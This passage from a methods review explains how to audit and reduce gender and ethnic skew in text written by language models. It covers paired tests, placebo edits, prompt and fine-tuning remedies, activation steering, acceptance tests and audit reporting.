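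For paired tests, editing a template is safer than asking a model to write a second CV. Chen and Xiao made 31 versions of each of 20 CVs, identical byte for byte except for a final section on community activities and interests. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes a method for real application essays, references and CVs. A model replaces names and gender markers with placeholders, and a different model checks the replacements. A text-comparison program then confirms that putting the original details back recreates the original document. This comparison doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so it is unlikely to miss unintended changes to the rest of the text.

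Even if the edit is perfect, a test may find no bias only because the model failed to identify the applicant's background. When Chen and Xiao made the ethnic cue explicit, every model identified the background every time, but with the subtlest cues, the models identified it between 9% and 69% of the time. The auditor can check for this problem by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what background it infers.

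A *placebo* edit changes the wording but not the demographic group, which helps to avoid mistaking sensitivity to any edit for bias. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), an audit of document-search software, compares swaps between racial groups with swaps between two names from the same group. It also replaces names with invented words and "dedicated" with "committed". If changing Emily to Lakisha moves a score by 1.2 points and changing Emily to another white woman's name moves it by 1.0, most of the effect is unrelated to race. No placebo is entirely neutral, since an invented word removes the recognisable name along with its associations.

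Before running the test, the auditor should also check that the two versions in each pair match in length, age, graduation year, experience and qualifications. When a model has to write both versions, a model from a different family should do the grading, as Yashwant and colleagues recommend, because a model may favour its own style.

A model judge needs to be calibrated against ratings from members of the groups concerned, separately for texts about each group. Suppose members of two groups would call 20% of the stories about their own group harmful. The judge catches 60% of the harmful stories about the first group and 90% of those about the second, with no false alarms. It therefore flags 12% of the stories about the first group and 18% of those about the second, and the difference comes entirely from its uneven detection rates. Dividing by 0.6 and 0.9 restores both figures to 20%, while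 dividing both by the average of 0.75 would give 16% and 24%.

Those catch rates also have margins of error. If the 60% comes from 50 stories that members of the group called harmful, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%, which would put the corrected share of harmful stories between 16% and 26%. As the Korean survey showed, a few hundred human answers may be more accurate on their own than a model corrected with them. The auditor should calculate one estimate from the human answers alone and another from the corrected judge, and use the judge only where it narrows the margin or covers stories that nobody has time to read.

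## Reducing the skew and checking that it stays reduced

A developer who finds a skew can change the prompt, train the model further or alter its internal calculations. Anyone can change a prompt, but the other two remedies require access to the model itself, which only the company has for most leading chatbots. Many remedies change how often a group appears without changing how the text describes its members. A remedy that works when users ask for a list of 20 people may also fail when they ask for one person at a time.

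### Asking for variety in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for a varied or balanced set of people. It works best when the model writes the whole set in one reply, because the text it continues then includes the people it has already written. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, asked three models for 24 stories at a time about professionals in each of 25 occupational groups. When the prompt only required every character to have a gender and an ethnicity, Llama 3.1 70B wrote exactly 12 women and 12 men for 8 of the 25 groups. When the prompt asked for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders", it did so for 21 groups. The number of evenly split groups rose from 11 to 16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 10 to 11 for GPT-4 Turbo.

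If a coin toss decided each character's gender, only 16% of batches would have exactly 12 women and 12 men. The models were therefore balancing their lists before anyone asked them to. The 24 stories in a batch were also shorter, at one to three sentences each, while a single story often ran to more than 800 words.

The model can't balance its answers across separate conversations because it has no record of the others. It would have to choose randomly each time, and post-trained models are very bad at that. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o, told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. Having the model work through a random procedure step by step didn't help, because the number it picked to start from wasn't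 random. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

Telling a model the target shares can move its output further from them. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on four small open models, with a target of equal numbers of men and women in each of a set of American occupations. The share of women in Qwen2.5-7B's output was on average 31 percentage points from the target without the instruction and 41 points with it. The same instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's gap from 36 points to 24, so developers have to test it on the model they use.

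Vaguer requests are no more reliable. In the Indian ritual stories, asking for a "different" story changed the mix of castes in some states but hardly changed the mix of religions.

### Drawing the identity outside the model

Because the model can't make a random choice, an ordinary program can instead draw an identity at random from a table of target shares and add it to the prompt. "Write a profile of an engineer" then becomes "Write a profile of an engineer, a 52-year-old woman". This takes little work beyond deciding what the table should contain and building it.

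The shares match the plan, apart from chance variation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) drew its personas from records of 100,000 adults, and their shares by age, gender, education and marital status were all within 2.3 percentage points of the source. The table can also preserve links between traits. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) draws each simulated social-media user's education from census figures for people of the same age, gender and race, which makes a 19-year-old with a doctorate unlikely.

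Traits that aren't in the table keep their old skew. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a bank of 743,010 generated personas whose designers balanced gender and set quotas for countries. Women are 48.9% of the personas, men 49.1% and non-binary people 2.0%. The designers did not control age, education or occupation, and the personas are younger and better educated than a real population, with too many students and technology workers.

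The program should act only on requests that leave the identity open. If a user asks for a story about a grandfather or a medieval pope, a randomly drawn identity would contradict the request. Google's image generator failed this way in 2024. A chatbot therefore needs to check what the user has already specified, and that check will sometimes be wrong.

Even when the draw works perfectly, it corrects only who appears in the text. Suppose an audit of 1,000 generated engineers finds 780 women, the number implied by Gemini's share in the occupation audit, and the developer wants to match a workforce that is 15% women. The program shuffles a list of 150 women and 850 men and puts one entry into each prompt. Suppose also that 80% of the women's biographies and 10% of the men's mention overcoming barriers (these two figures are invented).

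| | Before | After the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Women among 1,000 engineers | 780 | 150 |
| Women's biographies that mention barriers | 80% | 80% |
| Men's biographies that mention barriers | 10% | 10% |
| All biographies that mention barriers | 64.6% | 20.5% |

The number of women now matches the target exactly, but the model describes women just as it did before. The overall figure in the bottom row fell because there are fewer women, so someone who checked only that row would wrongly conclude that the stereotype had mostly disappeared. The auditor therefore has to recount the people and compare the descriptions again, separately for each gender. The descriptions could even get worse, because the prompts now draw attention to gender.

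*VERA-MH* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Its designers randomly assigned age, gender and financial stress to 100 simulated users, so these traits should not be correlated. The designers still warn that the model playing the users may stereotype them, particularly those with several minority identities.

The way a prompt conveys identity somewhat affects the skew. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), prompts that used names and prompts in interview form produced the fewest marked words in self-descriptions by every model tested. Explicit labels also led to more answers in languages other than English. A developer might therefore prefer "Write a profile of Keisha Brown" to "Write a profile of a Black woman". But the model may use fewer marked words simply because it sometimes fails to infer the identity from the name, in which case the text may no longer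 include the people the program selected.

### Having the model criticise its own answers

In 2023, Lahoti and colleagues had a model correct the lack of diversity in its own answers. The model wrote several critiques of a draft, revised the draft and voted on the revised versions. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but every answer takes several extra calls to the model. The results also come from 2023 models and are too old to be a guide to current ones.

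Dimgba and colleagues' method, Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation (BAME), uses the model's explanation of its own skew. The researchers count the characters in a batch of stories by gender and ethnicity, then give the model the counts and ask it to explain them. They include the explanation in a new prompt that requests another batch with equal proportions. Claude explained the skew among managers by saying that its training data probably contained more stories about white and Asian people in such jobs.

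For gender, BAME gave mixed results compared with simply asking for balance. The number of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men rose from 16 to 21 for Claude, but fell from 21 to 17 for Llama and from 11 to 8 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more women than men in its other 17 groups. Averages would not have shown these differences, since women made up between 50% and 54% of every model's characters under every prompt.

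Ethnic balance improved more. The researchers gave each of the eight combinations of two genders and four ethnic groups the same target share. Claude's representation ratios for these combinations ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 with the simple request for balance and from 0.7 to 1.3 with BAME. Llama's range narrowed from 0.6–1.8 to 0.85–1.3, while the lower end of GPT-4 Turbo's range hardly changed.

The improvement may not come from the explanations, though. The BAME prompt also includes a request for a balance of "genders within each ethnicity", which is missing from the simpler prompt and is what the eight combinations measure. A third prompt with the extra phrase but no explanation would have separated the two effects. It would also have taken much less work, because nobody would have had to label a first batch of stories.

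The descriptions changed too. The words Claude often used for Asian and Pacific Islander characters included "explained" and "patient" before BAME, and "implemented" and "led" afterwards. Dimgba and colleagues welcome the stronger sense of agency. But neither the target nor the request covered how to describe people, so a developer who wants to change only the shares should check for such side effects.

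### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompting method called *verbalized sampling* along with their theory of typicality bias. The prompt asks the model for five possible responses, each with a probability, sampled either from the full range of responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10. A program can then pick one of the five.

The idea is that post-training makes a model give the most typical answer to whatever the prompt requests. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that answer is one particular joke, but for a request for a range of jokes with their probabilities, it is a varied list, which may be close to the range in the original training text. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a range of American states with their probabilities, the average probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a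 large public collection of web text. Direct requests for a state mostly returned California and Texas.

In poems, stories and jokes, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. The drawbacks are that the model writes five texts for every one the user needs, and that quality falls if the list gets too long.

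These figures measure how much the texts differ in meaning, not who appears in them. Twenty stories about nurses could score as diverse because their plots differ, even if every nurse is a woman. Zhang and colleagues' theory also implies a limit on how much undoing the sharpening can reduce demographic skew. If a base model makes 87% of its nurses women and post-training raises that to 99%, undoing the sharpening would bring it back only to 87%. A developer who wanted equal numbers of men and women, or the proportions found in the workforce, would still need another remedy.

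Asking a model to state probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, may not be what makes its answers more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using questions that have many. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 89.8% of the possibilities and verbalized sampling covered 84.3%. For Llama 8B, the plain request covered 88.6% and verbalized sampling 89.8%. The questions were general and unrelated to demographics.

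The closest evidence about people comes from opinion polls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared GPT-4o with real American answers to 100 survey questions. The total variation distance from the real answers was 0.46 when the model answered as 100 personas, and fell to 0.22 when it estimated the whole distribution in one reply. That error is still too large for setting the demographics of a test population when a census table is available.

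### Fine-tuning towards a target

Further training can build the target shares into the model, so that no program has to edit the prompts. Jiang and colleagues add a special token for each gender to the model's vocabulary. The model produces one of these tokens before it starts to write, and training pushes the tokens' probabilities towards the target by reducing

$$\sum_a P^*(a)\ln\frac{P^*(a)}{P(a)}$$

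where $P^*(a)$ is the target share of group $a$ and $P(a)$ is the probability of its token. The sum is zero when the two match. If the target is 50% women and the model's probability is 10%, it is 0.51. A second part of the training rewards text that agrees with the token. The model thus makes its own random draw.

Jiang and colleagues tested two tasks. In one, the model stated a gender for a person in a given occupation. In the other, it wrote a story about a day in that person's life. These are the average gaps between Qwen2.5-7B's share of women and an equal share in the American occupations:

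| Method | Stated gender | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31 points | 38 points |
| Target shares in the prompt | 41 points | 35 points |
| Training on balanced examples | 5 points | 37 points |
| Preference training | 50 points | 36 points |
| Special tokens | 6 points | 38 points |

Training on balanced examples and the special tokens both solved the first task almost completely, since even a perfect model would have an average gap of about 4 points by chance with 100 answers per occupation. The preference training produced a gap of 50 points, which means that every person in an occupation had the same gender. None of the methods made much difference to the stories, and the other three models showed a similar pattern.

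Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and jobs become harder to override as the text gets longer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the special tokens did change the stories' emotional tone. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average gap for positive, negative and neutral stories fell from 30 points to 13. The labelling may also have hidden some improvement in gender skew. A model judge assigned the genders, which the stories often only imply, and it may have inferred them from the occupation. The researchers left race out of the story task because they considered it inappropriate there.

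The side effects were small. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of following instructions fell from 67.6 to 65.2, and its maths score barely changed. The training also worked for occupations that weren't in the training data, where the same model stayed within 5 points of an equal share. The method requires access to the model's vocabulary and weights.

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, trained two Llama models to match American workforce figures and reduced the divergence from them by 50% to 62%. They followed good practice by testing the models on professions and sentence templates held out of training. But they measured the probabilities the models assigned to sentences containing words such as "he" and "she", not text the models wrote. The gain may not carry over to written text, since the stories in Jiang and colleagues'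 experiment did not change.

Training can also target how a model describes people. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 750 sentences that each described a worker with at least one word for assertiveness, such as "confident", and at least one for warmth. It reports that this training succeeded and preference training failed. The aim is sensible, because stereotypes often describe men only as assertive and women only as warm. However, the 750 sentences came from just 18 templates, so the model may have learned a formula that makes every nurse and every engineer both confident and caring. Measuring how much the descriptions vary within each group would show whether it did.

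### Changing the model's internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Some activations represent a person's gender or race, and researchers with access to the model can change them as it writes. The evidence on people that models invent comes mainly from short fictional patient histories of the kind doctors use in teaching.

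Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, studied a version of OLMo that made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients women, compared with about 64% in American studies. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the activations for the last word from one layer, doubled them and inserted them while the model was writing about sarcoidosis. The model then made all of the patients men, and the rest of the text stayed fluent. The same thing happened with multiple sclerosis.

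The method controls gender completely, but its results are further from the real proportion than the original model's. To get 64% women, a program would have to choose about 35% of the requests at random and change the activations only for those. This again requires a random draw outside the model, and writing "a male patient" into the prompt would be easier. Race was harder to change because the information was spread over several layers.

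Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates activations into features that people can try to interpret. They found a feature associated with Black patients in two of Google's small Gemma models and switched it off. They compared this with a sentence in the prompt telling the model to avoid stereotyped demographics. The table gives the share of Black patients in 500 histories for each condition:

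| Condition | Original | Sentence in the prompt | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature had the larger effect each time. Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better but give no target, so we can't tell from these figures how far the model's share still is from that of real patients, or when it would fall too low. The feature also responds to words such as "cocaine" and "incarceration", so switching it off may remove more than information about race. The method was less successful in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risks from hospital notes.

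Interventions of this kind can also damage the text. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) counts as a success a model that no longer completed "Women are not suitable for" with a stereotype. The new completion began "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be", which makes no sense but would still get a perfect score on a test that measured only stereotypes.

### An acceptance test

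Before releasing a remedy, a developer should set a pass mark and then rerun the original audit with the same measures. "No significant difference from the target" is a poor pass mark because a skewed model can easily pass a small test. With a target of 50% women and 100 independent answers, a model that writes about women in 42 of them would pass. A better rule is that the whole margin of error must lie within a stated tolerance of the target. With 1,600 independent answers, the margin is about 2.5 points either side, so if the tolerance is 5 points, the model passes with a share between 47.5% and 52.5%.

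The prompts in this test must be new. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings of a request for balance, each on 100 answers, and every wording really produces 40% women. The best of the 20 will typically reach about 49% by chance. The developer will pick it and believe the problem is solved, and only a test on new prompts will reveal that the true figure is still 40%. New prompts also catch a remedy that merely blocks a phrase, as Google may have done in August 2026.

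The test should also use new formats. Qwen2.5-7B would have passed a test that asked for a gender and failed one that asked for a story. If the remedy relies on one kind of identity cue, the test should include others. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier chat messages and explicit descriptions of the user, and found that the conclusions about bias varied with the cue.

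The auditor should also count traits that the remedy didn't target. In van der Linden and colleagues' audit, the workers Gemini described varied much more in race than in gender. Other languages need their own tests, because the stereotypes in StereoTales changed with the language.

A remedy can also make a model less accurate, so the developer should compare error rates before and after applying it. The test should include requests that already state an identity, requests with a historical setting, and factual questions about differences between groups. Instructions to be unbiased have made models worse at answering such factual questions. If 300 test requests produce no errors, the true error rate on requests like them is probably below 1%.

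Three common results look like success in the headline figure but not in the others:

| Result | What improves | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed default | Women are no longer missing | The gap from the target changes sign and the top-1 share stays high |
| Neutral evasion | Women's share of the characters with a stated gender | Fewer characters have a stated gender, and the number of women may fall |
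| More women in the same old terms | Women's share of all characters | The marked words and the themes of women's biographies don't change |

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, give a clear example of a reversed default. They had six leading models each create an American chief executive 30 times. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the executives were women, compared with 33.0% of real American chief executives and 49.8% of the population. A test that checked only for missing women would pass all six models, even though some of them created only women.

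Neutral evasion is easy to miss because auditors often discard characters without a label. Suppose that before the remedy, 950 of 1,000 characters have a stated gender and 190 of those (20%) are women. Afterwards, only 400 have a stated gender and 160 of those (40%) are women. Women's share of the gendered characters has doubled, but the number of women has fallen from 190 to 160. Zheng and colleagues therefore report the fraction of outputs they could label, which in this example drops from 95% to 40%. That fraction is informative only if the labelling program has a "not stated" option, as in Gadhia and colleagues' study. A sudden rise in neutral text after a remedy is suspicious, although neutral text isn't always evasion, as the animal stories showed.

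If a model writes about more women but describes them in the same terms as before, the counts will be right and the bias will show only in the descriptions. To check for this, the auditor can rerun the word comparison from GAS(P) on the new text with the same prior and threshold. The number of texts per gender should also stay the same, because a word is more likely to reach the threshold in a larger sample.

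The developer should repeat the whole test after each model update, because biases that have decreased can return, as they did in some of the models Cao and colleagues tested. Each test should reuse some prompts to show what has changed and include some new ones in case the model has adapted to the old ones.

### What an audit report has to state

A report has to begin with the target the text is compared against and the reasons for choosing it. Zheng and colleagues list four decisions behind any target: what the audit counts and for what use, whose representation matters, how much weight each person gets, and which categories and data turn this into numbers. Auditors of bedtime stories might count main characters, choose the country's residents rather than its workers as the population that matters, weight them equally and take the shares from the census. In their own audit of 51,840 generated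 characters, Zheng and colleagues found that replacing targets like these with equal shares changed the measured distance between the same text and its target by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The report then needs to give the exact prompts (including any hidden instructions), the number of answers to each prompt, and the model version and settings, so that readers can generate the text again. It should also state how many answers the auditor discarded and why. *PersonaFactory*, for example, gives the number of personas generated (795,743) and the number that passed its filters.

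Readers need to know the label categories, the original wording that went into each one, the share of people left unlabelled, and the labelling method's error rates for each group. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) is a good model for describing a test population. It reports the exact frequency of every trait among its 500 invented patients, because any claim about a disparity depends on these frequencies. It also explains the set's unusual features: ages are spread evenly from 18 to 80 because the set is meant as a stress test, the slight majority of men (51.6%) arose by chance in the random draw, and the 135 job titles had to fit into six groups.

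Publishing the generated text matters as much as publishing the method, because nobody can generate a model's answers again once the company withdraws it. If the answers were published, other people can still relabel them or compare them with a different population.

A report that evaluates a remedy should give the exact change and all the results from before and after, including the measures that got worse. It should also list the versions the developer tried and rejected, because a reader who knows that the chosen prompt was the best of 20 will want to see how it did on new questions.
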